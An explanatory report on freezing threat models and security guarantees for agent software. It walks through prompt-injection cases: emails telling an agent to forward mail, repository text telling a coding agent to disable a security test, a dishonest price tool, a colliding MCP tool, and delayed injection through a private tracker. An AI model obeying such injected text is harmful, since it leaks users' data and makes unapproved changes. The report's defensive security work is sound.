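# Release gates for security-critical agent software: when a threat model and its guarantees may be frozen

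## Agent software, threat models and release gates

In agent software, a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs, called tools, carry them out. An action might be opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page, and the result goes back to the model as text. Companies and volunteer projects ship agent software for answering mail, writing code and filing expenses. Some of them also publish a threat model, a document stating what the software protects, from whom, under which assumptions and by which controls. A threat model can include promises about what an attacker cannot make the software do. Before releasing a version, the maker has to decide whether to freeze those promises for that version, so that users can hold the maker to them.

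The main difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

### One tool call from start to finish

Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls, requests human approval and applies permissions. Definitions vary, however. Anthropic's own definition covers written instructions as well as guardrails, while OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the word for the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. OpenAI adds that a harness does not by itself provide isolation, which has to come from the execution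 environment and the controls around it.

In a hypothetical example, a small open-source project builds an assistant for its maintainers. The assistant reads a private code repository and the project's incoming mail, most of it from strangers. It can run shell commands and has network access.

A maintainer asks the agent to summarise the new mail. The harness combines the developers' standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the maintainer's request into one run of text, the context, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to call the mail tool. The harness checks that its rules permit the call, runs it and appends the result, the text of a dozen messages, to the context. From then on, the context contains sentences written by strangers as well as the maintainer's request.

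One message reports a bug, and the model proposes a shell command to search the private repository for the faulty function. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the maintainer. If the command runs, it has whatever access rights the harness has given it. Its output is added to the context, and the loop repeats. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software carries out every resulting action, including file and network access, and developers can write that software to refuse.

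### Where prompt injection enters

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox in which one email contains instructions to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The maintainers' assistant is exposed to such text when its mail tool returns a result. Injections can also arrive through sources other than mail. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug in a private repository, and text in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test.

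Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. David C expects that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can trick into using them.

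Makers label the parts of the context by role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal states reflect those labels. They trained classifiers on the internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then fed in text whose style suggested one role and whose label named another, the classifiers' readings mostly followed the style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The finding fits the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

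Some models resist indirect prompt injection much better than others. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had an easier job than most real ones because they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers therefore call the figures an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves, not a frequency to expect in practice.

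A 0.5% success rate can still add up to a large risk over many attempts. Throughout the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a mailbox open to strangers does not limit how many emails an attacker can send.

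Google (2025), in a white paper on agent security, asks developers whether their agent can "clearly distinguish trusted user inputs" from untrusted context. On this evidence, no maker should answer with an unqualified yes. David C advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. In a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google’s approach to AI Agents*, Google acknowledges that restrictions in ordinary code are insensitive to context and can make a versatile agent much less useful, but also that the model's judgement alone "cannot yet offer sufficiently robust guarantees". Google wants to combine the two, which is sensible for a product as a whole, but a guarantee that an agent cannot do something can rest only on the restrictions in ordinary code.

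### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line on a system diagram that separates trust domains, each under a single authority. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, defines the line similarly but calls it a threat boundary. The maintainers' assistant has several trust boundaries. Mail from strangers crosses one when it enters the model's context, and the model's proposed commands cross another when they reach the harness.

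Both lines appear in the threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills that open-source maintainers run on their own workstations. Magpie's maintainers treat people who write mail, bug reports and comments as untrusted. They call the model a "semi-trusted executor" and treat any command or file that the model can write as untrusted input to the code that decides whether to run it. Their list of adversaries includes a "steered agent", meaning the model after it has read hostile text. The steered agent can produce any command text and write any file that the sandbox (a confined area that the operating system enforces) leaves open. It can reach the rest of the machine only through the enforcement code and the operator's approvals.

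Marking a boundary in a threat model does not enforce it. Nothing reliably stops an agent from treating text in an incoming email as an instruction, but a few lines of code can refuse a shell command, however the model came to propose it. OpenAI therefore tells security teams to trace the path from low-trust text to a consequential action, then find the independent boundary that limits the effect. In its coding example, hostile text may well fool the agent into wasting time or proposing a harmful change. But the change never reaches production, because repository policy blocks the dependency and the agent has no authority to merge code. OpenAI says the purpose of the threat model is to distinguish an attempted action from a completed impact.

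### The four questions

Threat modelling means finding such paths and deciding what to do about them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Much of the field organises that analysis around four questions. Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the purpose of each question and why he worded it as he did.

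*What are we working on?* Teams usually answer with a diagram of components and the data that flows between them. For the assistant, the diagram would show the mailbox, the model, the harness, the shell, the repository and the network. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen everything it has ever built.

Asking plainly "What can go wrong?" keeps people from arguing over what counts as a threat. One answer is that a stranger's email might cause the model to read a private file and post it to a server.

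*What are we going to do about it?* The makers can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. Cutting off network access would eliminate many of the ways a file could leak, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. Accepting a risk is legitimate too, and W3C asks specification writers to record the risks they accept so that readers can see the writers knew of the threat.

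In the fourth question, *Did we do a good job?*, Shostack uses "good" to mean both effective and efficient. The question began as a largely mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats) and grew to include whether the team filed the bugs and fixed them. The Manifesto's version is whether the job was "good enough", which Shostack finds helpful for beginners but a distraction from the longer view. Neither version is enough to decide when a promise is ready to publish, because a team can honestly answer "better than last time" without having grounds to promise that something "cannot" happen.

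### Guarantees, aims and disclaimed properties

The answers to the third question are statements about the software that commit its maker to very different things. A guarantee is a security property that the maker claims for a named version under stated conditions, and a violation counts as a defect. One of Apache Magpie's guarantees is "Magpie never sends email; it creates drafts." It applies when the user works through Magpie's own mail adapters. The entry also lists the symptom of a violation (mail is sent) and its severity (high).

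An aim is a property that the maker is working towards but does not yet claim. Magpie's maintainers want any adapter that applies patches to identify the reviewed patch by its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and to refuse any other patch. The project currently has only documentation for such adapters, so the maintainers list this as a design requirement rather than a claimed property, and nobody may use it to decide a vulnerability report.

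A disclaimed property is a protection that the maker says the software does not provide. The first on Magpie's list is a guarantee that the language model follows the skill, the written instructions for a task. The maker also warns that a skill's statement that it never does something does not prevent the skill from doing it when it runs.

One subject can fall into two of these classes. Magpie's maintainers want every adapter to send passwords and access tokens only over verified encrypted connections. They claim this for eight named tools and record the framework-wide rule as a target. If someone finds a tool outside those eight sending a token unencrypted, the maintainers will want to look at it, but the finding doesn't contradict their claim.

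### Release gates and the freeze

A release gate is a decision point that a version must pass before it ships. Magpie's maintainers treat the threat model for their security skills as a "release-blocking artefact". They regard a skill that drafts fixes as unreviewed if it touches the private tracker of security reports and has no row in the threat model. Freezing a threat model means keeping it and its guarantees unchanged for one version, so that later changes need a new version or a recorded correction.

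Threat modellers have reason to be wary of freezing a threat model. W3C calls the best threat models "living documents that require continuous updates", since features change and attackers learn, and the Manifesto values continuous refinement over a single delivery. Developers can do both if they keep revising a working copy and include a frozen copy with each release. Published agent threat models already tend towards this. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, for an open agent platform, has the version number 1.0-draft, and its text describes it as a living document. The header of Magpie's threat model ties it to one exact state of the source code. This is a first step towards version binding, which must also fix the language model, the configuration and the tools.

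Three groups of people need a frozen copy of the threat model and its guarantees. Users choose and configure a product based on what it promises, and the Shostack + Friends Blog points out that a published threat model lets buyers see whether they must add controls of their own. Testers need a fixed guarantee to try to break. People who report flaws need to know whether they have found a breach of a guarantee or something the maker had already disclaimed. Suppose a researcher shows in March that an agent can be made to break its guarantee, and in April the maker quietly adds an exception to the web page. Without a fixed copy of the March version, they have no shared text for discussing whether the guarantee was broken.

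Freezing a guarantee too early can also make a false claim look settled. The makers of the maintainers' assistant want to announce that it "cannot leak private files", but the claim names no version, attacker or control. The assistant reads text from strangers and has access to private files, a shell and an outgoing network connection, which together are everything a leak requires. Asking the maintainer to approve outgoing mail would not rule out a leak. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer records and drafts replies, where approval can stop the sending but leave disclosure possible by another permitted path. It is also unclear what "leak" covers, since if an outside company hosts the model, that company receives every file the model reads. Before this claim could pass a gate, the makers would need a stated threat, written trust assumptions, a control that exists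 in the shipped build and a test that can fail.

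## The parts of a declared security guarantee

A guarantee that users can hold a maker to is a conditional statement. Written out in full, it has this form:

*For every attacker in class T, if assumptions A hold and control C runs as specified, then property P holds in version V.*

P is the property the maker promises. Increment's *An introduction to approachable threat modeling* calls such a property an invariant, which is something that must stay true of a system so that it still does its job safely even if bad things happen.

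Most statements in a program's documentation are not guarantees in this sense. *not a security issue* (2026), an essay on vulnerability reports, counts a broken statement as a vulnerability only if it was a security promise that somebody relied on. If the documentation says that a function returns null on error and the function throws an exception instead, the mismatch belongs in the public bug tracker. A function that is documented to escape HTML but doesn't is a vulnerability, because developers were relying on it to neutralise hostile text.

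One guarantee in the Apache Groovy programming language fits the form well. It concerns an attack much like the one on the maintainers' assistant, in which a stranger's document makes a program read a private file. An XML document can begin with a document type declaration, which can make the parser fetch a local file and insert its contents. The declaration can also define short names that expand into enough text to exhaust the machine's memory.

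Apache Groovy's *Threat Model* contains all five parts, though not in one place. The attackers (T) can submit documents to an application but cannot change its code or configuration. The maintainers assume (A) that the underlying Java runtime is trustworthy and patched, and that the developer has left the `allowDocTypeDeclaration` setting at its default, false. With that default, the parser rejects document type declarations and switches on secure processing (C). The maintainers promise that parsing will not fetch a file through such a declaration or expand a "bomb" (P). The threat model applies to the 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 release lines and the alpha releases of 6.0 (V).

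### Taking the parts away one at a time

Apache Groovy's maintainers limit their guarantee with a closed list of what an attacker can do. By default, they treat a finding that needs any other capability as outside the model. If they left attackers out of the guarantee, they would be promising that nobody can make the parser read a private file. That would be false, because anyone who can edit the application's settings can turn the declarations back on. An attacker who can supply a script doesn't need the parser, since a Groovy program can read any file that the Java runtime can. Users would have to guess at a narrower meaning, and different users would guess different things.

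If a guarantee is published without its assumptions, a developer who has changed the default, for example to accept an old file format, can't tell from the guarantee that they have lost the protection. The Apache Software Foundation therefore asks its projects to publish their assumptions along with their guarantees, for example that the software should connect only to trusted databases. A mathematically proved guarantee also needs its assumptions stated. The Open Source Security Foundation warns on its project badge pages, such as the one for *modonome*, that "even formal methods can fail if the specifications or assumptions are wrong".

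Apache Magpie, a piece of agent software, shows how a guarantee can omit an assumption. The project promises on its website's front page never to merge, push, send mail or change a label without a maintainer confirming first. In the threat model, the matching claim holds only if the harness's prompts are on. Harnesses have modes that skip those prompts. Apache Magpie's maintainers call such modes unsupported for skills that change anything, with one exception, but nothing detects them at runtime. Someone who has read only the front page could switch the prompts off and lose the protection without noticing.

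If the maker names no control, the claim is only a statement of intent. A user of Groovy could not tell whether private files are safe because the parser refuses declarations or because nobody has sent a hostile one yet. Naming the control lets the user look it up and settles who is responsible for it. For instance, Groovy's parsers for YAML, TOML and CSV limit how deeply a document can be nested, but only because Jackson, a library they depend on, has limits by default. The maintainers acknowledge that this is not "an explicit Groovy decision". A new version of Jackson could loosen the limit without any change to Groovy's code.

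A security guarantee needs to name the versions it covers, because it may be true of some and not others. For example, from version 6.0.0, Groovy's JSON parser rejects documents nested more than 1,000 levels deep unless a developer changes the limit. On the 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 lines, applications have to enforce a limit themselves.

Removing the test does not change the wording of the guarantee. The formula has no letter for the test because the test is a reason to believe the claim, not part of it. Two makers can publish identical guarantees even if one feeds the parser a hostile document before every release and the other has never tried it, and a user cannot tell from the guarantees which maker runs the test.

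### When a guarantee fails, and when it cannot fail

If a private file leaks, there are four possible explanations. The attacker was outside T, an assumption in A did not hold, the control did not run as specified, or the guarantee was false because the property failed even though none of the other three problems occurred.

Read strictly, the formula also excuses the maker when the control breaks, because a conditional guarantee doesn't apply if its condition is false. The maker could then answer every bug report by pointing out that the control had not run as specified. To prevent this, the maker has to also state unconditionally that C is present in version V and works. Operators and other suppliers are responsible for making the assumptions (A) true, while the maker is responsible for the control (C).

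A guarantee can also be true but worthless because of what it assumes. For example, the makers of a mail-reading agent could assume that nobody will send it hostile mail, then correctly promise that no mail will cause a leak. Each added assumption makes a guarantee easier to keep but less useful. Before publishing a guarantee, its makers should check that a real user could satisfy all of its assumptions at once and still use the product for its purpose.

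### The Security Target of the Common Criteria

Security evaluators used most of these parts long before agent software existed. Licensed laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems under the Common Criteria, an international standard published as ISO/IEC 15408. The vendor states its claims in a Security Target, a document that covers one identified version of one product.

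The vendor first defines the security problem. Each threat has an agent, an asset and an adverse action. If a stranger on the network might read stored keys, the stranger is the agent, the keys are the asset and reading them is the adverse action. The vendor adds any policies the user's organisation imposes and lists assumptions about where the product will run, for example that the administrators are competent and the server room is locked.

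The objectives come next, some for the product and some for its environment. The vendor translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, mostly from a standard catalogue, and explains how the product meets each one. Assurance requirements set out what the developer and the evaluators must do, including testing, to check the result.

A written rationale connects these parts. Every threat must lead to at least one objective, and every objective for the product must trace back to a threat or a policy. Assumptions can lead only to objectives for the environment. Evaluators accept assumptions without testing them, so the standard does not let a vendor make any about the product's own behaviour. For example, a vendor cannot assume that its firewall filters packets correctly, because that is what it has to prove. The layout of the document thus enforces the same division between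 A and C.

A certificate confirms that a product meets its Security Target, which may set modest requirements. Windows 2000 received its certificate in 2002 against a US government profile meant for a non-hostile and well-managed community of users. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance to a company whose servers faced the open internet. A certificate also covers only the evaluated version, so a vendor who changes the product needs a further assessment.

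### Assurance cases

Evaluators also need to know why a set of test results supports a claim. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways explain this in a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. An assurance case contains a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions made. The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Writers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

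For Groovy's XML guarantee, the argument would be that both attacks need a document type declaration, and the default parser rejects every such declaration, so neither attack can start. The evidence could be a test that gives the release build's parser a document written to fetch a local file, and passes only if the parser rejects the document.

The test could pass even if the claim were false. The machine-readable companion to Apache Groovy's threat model names four components to which the default setting applies. If Groovy had a fifth way of parsing XML that ignored the setting, an attacker could use it and the test would still pass. A reviewer who reads the argument can ask whether the list is complete. Agents usually have many more ways to move data than a parser does, so this kind of gap is more likely. In OpenAI's customer-records example, even sound evidence that the approval step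 works would not rule out a leak by another path.

No single standard appears to require all four conditions (threat, assumptions, control and test) before a maker freezes a guarantee. The criterion combines several practices, taking threats, assumptions and a fixed product version from the Security Target. W3C asks people who write web specifications for a similar record of threats, assumptions, responsibilities left to others, responses and remaining risk. The assurance case adds that the evidence must bear on the exact claim, and agent threat models such as Magpie's add that a control must work even after hostile text has taken over the model.

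### How Apache Magpie records its claims

Apache Magpie's maintainers record their claims in a form that a volunteer project can manage without a laboratory. Their threat model, which the header describes as maintainer-reviewed in November 2026, lists 36 claimed properties and 17 disclaimed ones. Each claimed property has a row in a table with six entries. One of the rows, slightly shortened, concerns private mailing lists:

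| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-C2 |
| Property | Private-list content reaches only models in the approved registry; a gate stops the skill on any other model |
| Conditions | The privacy tool is configured |
| Violation symptom | Information leak: content sent to an unapproved model |
| Severity | Critical |
| Provenance | Documented |

The symptom describes what a breach would look like to a tester or user. Apache Magpie's maintainers choose it from six terms: crash, information leak, wrong output, unapproved action, check bypass and code execution. Severity is critical if a breach would lead to stolen credentials, code running outside the sandbox or embargoed content becoming public. Nine of the 36 properties have that rating. An unapproved change to a code host, mailbox or vulnerability record is rated high, and a skipped check is rated medium.

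Each row of the table contains only part of a guarantee. A separate section describes the attackers, and the header gives the version. The assumptions are split among the conditions column, the section on dependencies and a list of operators' duties. The table has no column for the test or the control. The row on private lists mentions the gate in the property, but for other claims a reader has to look further to find out whether code enforces the guarantee or it depends only on the model following instructions.

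Apache Groovy's maintainers keep a similar record (condition, violation, severity and provenance) as a data file, so that scanning tools can use it to sort their findings. If the prose and the data file disagree, the prose takes precedence. Magpie's maintainers have adopted the same rule for any data file they produce later.

### The Alpha-Omega rubric

Magpie's maintainers took the structure of their document from a rubric by Alpha-Omega, an organisation that funds security work on open source software. A threat model laid out in this way has nineteen sections. After the header, it covers:

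- what is in and out of scope, and where the trust boundaries run;
- the environment, configurations, inputs, outputs and dependencies;
- the adversaries, the claimed properties and the disclaimed ones;
- what users must do themselves, common misuses and known false alarms;
- the events that trigger a revision, the rules for classifying reports and the open questions.

A maker who works through these headings has to write down attackers, assumptions and disclaimers as well as promises, so the headings cover most of the conditional form. The first three of Magpie's six symptoms also come from the rubric. The maintainers left out the rubric's terms for memory errors, which don't apply to a collection of prompts and command-line tools, and added the other three symptoms for agents and their guards.

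The closest match in the Common Criteria is the Security Target's security problem definition. None of the nineteen headings corresponds to the Security Target's assurance requirements. A project can fill in every section honestly and still have no check that would fail if one of its claims were false.

### What provenance tags record

Magpie's maintainers give every claim a provenance tag, which records where it came from. A claim is "documented" if a maintainer-written file in the repository states it, and "maintainer" if a member of the project's management committee has confirmed it on the record. An "assumption" is a cautious default that nobody has ratified. An "inferred" claim comes from reading the code or noticing that a feature is missing. Of the 36 claimed properties, 27 are documented and nine have the maintainer tag. All 17 disclaimers are documented.

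Under the strict policy that Magpie's maintainers have chosen, nobody can close a vulnerability report because of a claim tagged as inferred or as an assumption. This protects reporters from a drafter's guesswork. As a related safeguard, Apache APISIX's *Threat Model* (2026) requires every inferred claim to also appear in a list of open questions for the maintainers to answer.

Projects usually remove the weaker tags by asking people. For Apache Unomi (2026), the foundation's security team drafted a threat model from a rubric and gave it to the project's management committee to ratify. The developer potiuk, who submitted the draft, counted about 16 documented and 30 inferred claims in it. According to the *Threat Model* (2026) for the database Apache Doris, an early version had 2 documented, 45 maintainer and 37 inferred claims. After its drafters interviewed committers in May 2026, version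 1.0 had 2 documented, 88 maintainer and no inferred claims.

Reaching zero inferred claims is progress, because it means the people responsible for the code have agreed to the claims. But a committer can answer in good faith and still be wrong about what the current build does. The count therefore doesn't show that anyone has verified the claims, though a reader could easily assume it does.

The documented tag has the same limit. Apache Magpie's claim about private mailing lists is tagged as documented, yet in one issue from the project's history the gate approved a host outside the foundation. Magpie's maintainers also base their promise that every change waits for confirmation partly on the project's design principles, under which a change that violates any principle is wrong "even if every test passes". This is a sensible rule for contributors, since tests never cover everything. But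 it only establishes how Magpie should behave, and a guarantee is a claim about how a particular version does behave.

"Documented" doesn't mean the same thing in every project. For Apache Groovy's maintainers, it can also mean that somebody verified the claim in the source code. That is stronger than a sentence in a README, but it isn't the same as running the release and trying to break it.

Magpie has automated checks for some of its claims, and a few appear in the conditions column. For example, the check for the claim that its tools send no telemetry is only advisory unless someone runs it in strict mode. A separate column for tests would make such details easy to find and show which claims have no test.

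### False friends

The table of disclaimed properties has a column headed "false friend" for features that look like controls for a property but aren't. A comment in Apache Groovy's data file explains the term as "Looks like security, is not". Groovy's best example is `SecureASTCustomizer`, a component that filters what a script may contain. People can bypass it despite its name, and the maintainers expect them to.

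Agent software has many such features because harnesses contain many partial restrictions. Magpie's egress gateway limits which internet hosts programs can contact, but it does not inspect what they send, and it affects only programs that honour the proxy settings. A user might reasonably take it for protection against leaks, although, according to the false-friend column, data can still leave through an allowed host such as github.com. Another Magpie component, agent-guard, checks certain shell commands before they run, but it does not stop a command from reading the folder that holds a user's private login keys.

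These entries prevent a common misreading, in which a user sees a restriction (a C in the conditional form), assumes it is there to stop leaks, and credits the maker with a promise (a P) the maker never made.

A disclaimer can be too broad, just as a guarantee can. Magpie's maintainers say that the harness's lists of forbidden shell commands are not a security control. An earlier draft of that disclaimer also covered the harness's rules for its own file tools, which the harness does enforce. That draft would have led the maintainers to dismiss a bug they had in fact fixed, and they narrowed the wording.

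Giving the reason for a disclaimer helps people apply it to cases the maker did not foresee. *not a security issue* praises the download tool curl for listing sixteen kinds of bug that its maintainers do not treat as vulnerabilities and explaining each in a paragraph. For example, a transfer that never ends does not count as a vulnerability, because any application that uses curl already has to cope with stalled connections. According to the essay, simply declaring denial of service out of scope would not have helped.

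### The assistant's record

The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant can now start a record for their claim, though so far they have only the sentence they wanted to announce.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property (P) | The assistant cannot leak private files |
| Version (V) | |
| Attackers (T) | |
| Assumptions (A) | |
| Control (C) | |
| Symptom of a violation | |
| Test | |

Taken literally, this record commits the makers to far more than they intend. It would be a breach if a thief stole a maintainer's laptop and used the assistant to copy the private repository, or if a maintainer mistakenly asked the assistant to post a private file in public. The record also gives users nothing they can check.

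The makers could publish their sentence today, before they have filled in the blanks, by presenting it as an aim instead of a guarantee and welcoming reports so that they can make improvements. The Apache Software Foundation suggests this approach for difficult cases.

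## Stating the threats

A threat can support a guarantee only if the maker identifies an attacker with listed capabilities, the entry point where that attacker acts, the asset at risk and an observable outcome. The term "prompt injection" names a technique without specifying who the attacker is, what they can do or what harm follows, so nobody can check a maker's promise to prevent it.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format to analyse the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. For each of 48 threats, it records the actor, the surface where the actor works, the capability needed, the goal, and the deployment designs to which the threat applies. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant controls the tool that supplies price quotes, which returns a range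 of $50 to $80. The shopping agent has a safety check for such cases, but a change to the agent's instructions has loosened it, so the agent copies the range into the payment authorisation. The user approves it as "headroom", and the merchant charges $80. A tester can reproduce this attack and see whether the $80 payment goes through.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists "Prompt injection or goal hijack causes unsafe tool execution" as a main threat. This is a fair reminder to developers, but it doesn't specify the attacker, who could be a user, a stranger or a tool supplier, and two testers could disagree about what counts as unsafe.

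Careful teams also write vague threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with co-authors from the automotive industry, one team used STRIDE, a method based on six kinds of threat, and documented 27 threats. The researchers confirmed 12 of them but could not judge the other 15 because the descriptions lacked information. For example, the team had agreed that an attacker could hack a phone but had not discussed how. Another team used a variant called eSTRIDE and documented 13 threats, all of which were detailed enough to judge and correct.

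The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant could replace "prompt injection" with this statement:

*Someone who can send mail to the project, and has no other access, writes a message that causes the assistant to send text from a private repository file to anywhere except that repository or the model's provider.*

Without the exception for the provider, the assistant would breach the guarantee whenever the model read a private file. The makers exempt the repository but not the website that hosts it, because the site also hosts public issues where anyone could read a leaked file. They also have to decide what counts as text from a file. A summary of a private design document could harm the project, but a tester often couldn't tell whether a paragraph came from the document. The makers therefore limit the guarantee to text the assistant has copied or encoded, and will have to state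 that it doesn't cover summaries.

### Attackers that agents add

Apache Magpie's maintainers describe attackers as personas and list what each can and cannot do. The malicious reporter, P1, can write any mail body, headers and attachments. P1 may try to steal private information or to make the agent close a genuine vulnerability report as invalid.

Attacks through outside content can also be delayed. In one scenario in Magpie's threat model, a skill copies a hostile report with hidden instructions into the project's private tracker. A week later, a different skill reads the entry and the instructions take effect. The maintainers therefore treat text in the private tracker as untrusted, even though outsiders cannot open it. The maintainers' assistant has the same problem if it saves a stranger's bug report in the private repository.

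Magpie's maintainers added three personas, P6 to P8, when they extended their threat model from the security skills to the whole framework. P6 is the steered agent, and the code that checks its commands treats an injected instruction and an honest mistake the same way.

Sources differ on whether to count the model as an attacker. Aviv and colleagues treat agents as attack surfaces and attribute malicious behaviour to whoever operates or compromises them. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide for agent systems, includes compromised agents among the possible attackers. Naming the person is clearer for deciding who was responsible. However, treating the steered agent as the attacker is more useful for designing a control, because the control has to withstand any output from the model.

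P7 is a hostile repository, one that the operator clones or opens but has not adopted. Its owner can commit any file, including files where Magpie looks for configuration. An attack may not involve the model. In one past Magpie problem, git hooks and filter drivers, which are programs that git starts automatically, could run outside the sandbox. The maintainers' rule is that opening a repository must not be enough to install an attacker's code.

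A compromised tool server is harder to place among these personas. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets somebody else run the server. Whoever controls the server writes the tool descriptions and results that the model reads, and sees whatever the agent sends. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a camera store's competitor registers a tool whose name collides with the genuine price tool's. The tool returns correct quotes, so nothing looks wrong, but the requests it receives reveal live transaction identifiers, which the competitor then uses to call payment functions reserved for another party.

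Magpie has no persona for this attacker. The closest is P3, a compromised software dependency that runs code with the agent host's privileges. The maintainers also disclaim protection against a malicious MCP server that users have added to their own configuration. A dedicated persona would be worth adding because two of the MCP servers Magpie uses follow the latest upstream code instead of a fixed version.

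P8 is a compromised distribution source, which could be a third-party supplier of skills or Magpie's own main branch. The maintainers include their own branch because its rules currently require automated checks but no approving review. Marketplace installations come straight from that branch without a signature, so a change that only one person has seen can reach users.

This last attacker can replace the harness, including any restriction that would stop a hostile email. The assistant's makers cannot cover both attackers with the same control, so they limit their first guarantee to attacks by people who send mail.

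| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property (P) | Incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to send text copied or encoded from a private repository file anywhere except that repository or the model's provider |
| Version (V) | |
| Attackers (T) | Anyone who can send mail to the project. They can write any text, headers and attachments, send any number of messages, and make the model produce any output once it has read one |
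| Entry point | Results of the mail tool, and any saved copy of a message that the assistant reads later |
| Assumptions (A) | |
| Control (C) | |
| Symptom of a violation | Copied or encoded text from a private file arrives anywhere else |
| Test | |

A thief with a maintainer's laptop no longer breaches the guarantee, and neither does a maintainer who mistakenly asks the assistant to publish a file.

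### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP list

STRIDE is named after the initials of its six categories, which GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* defines briefly. The examples below adapt threats that Magpie's maintainers recorded for its mail-importing skills.

| Category | Meaning | Threat to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | A stranger forges the sender line to look like a known committer |
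| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Hidden instructions change how the assistant classifies a bug report |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | A reporter later denies having sent a report |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone without authorisation | A message asks for a receipt that includes the whole earlier thread |
| Denial of service | Denying or degrading service | Thousands of bogus messages use up the assistant's budget |
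| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | A message tells the assistant to act as a bug-fixing tool and apply a patch |

STRIDE sorts threats by effect rather than technique, so prompt injection appears here under tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. Sorting by effect suits a guarantee because a tester can observe effects.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) objects that STRIDE was built around deterministic systems and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. It also describes a taxonomy that assigns all 38 of its MCP threats to STRIDE categories. These points are compatible because an analyst may be able to classify a threat under STRIDE without having used STRIDE to find it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for agent-specific attacks, such as context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. An analyst who examines one component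 at a time can also miss threats that arise from several components together. Magpie's maintainers recorded the week-long tracker attack in a separate list of threats that span multiple skills.

MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent framework, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has analysts work through a checklist for each layer, then look for seven attack patterns that cross layers. For the assistant, the threats would include logs that contain private source code at the monitoring layer and rogue tool servers at the ecosystem layer. In one cross-layer pattern, an attacker overwhelms a human reviewer and manipulates their trust, for example by burying one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones.

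Because MAESTRO is broad, many of the entries it produces aren't threats that developers can make guarantees about, even if they can act on them. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies MAESTRO to OpenClaw. One of its five entries for monitoring is "Missing Safety Evaluations", which doesn't specify an attacker or outcome. Other entries describe settings that a user might get wrong, such as letting anyone message the agent.

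*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by the software security community OWASP, lists ten risks and connects most of them to incidents. For example, it links "agent goal hijack" to EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Other risks on the list could affect the maintainers' assistant. A reporter's sample code might run on the maintainer's machine, or a polished explanation might persuade the maintainer to approve something harmful. The entry on messages between agents doesn't apply, because there is only one agent.

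According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list. The list is good evidence of what specialists have seen and worry about, but they did not derive it from any particular product's design. It has no heading for repudiation or for a flood of mail, and the makers cannot learn from it which of their files matter. The makers would do best to apply STRIDE at each trust boundary, then use MAESTRO and the OWASP list to check for threats they missed.

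### How complete threat lists are

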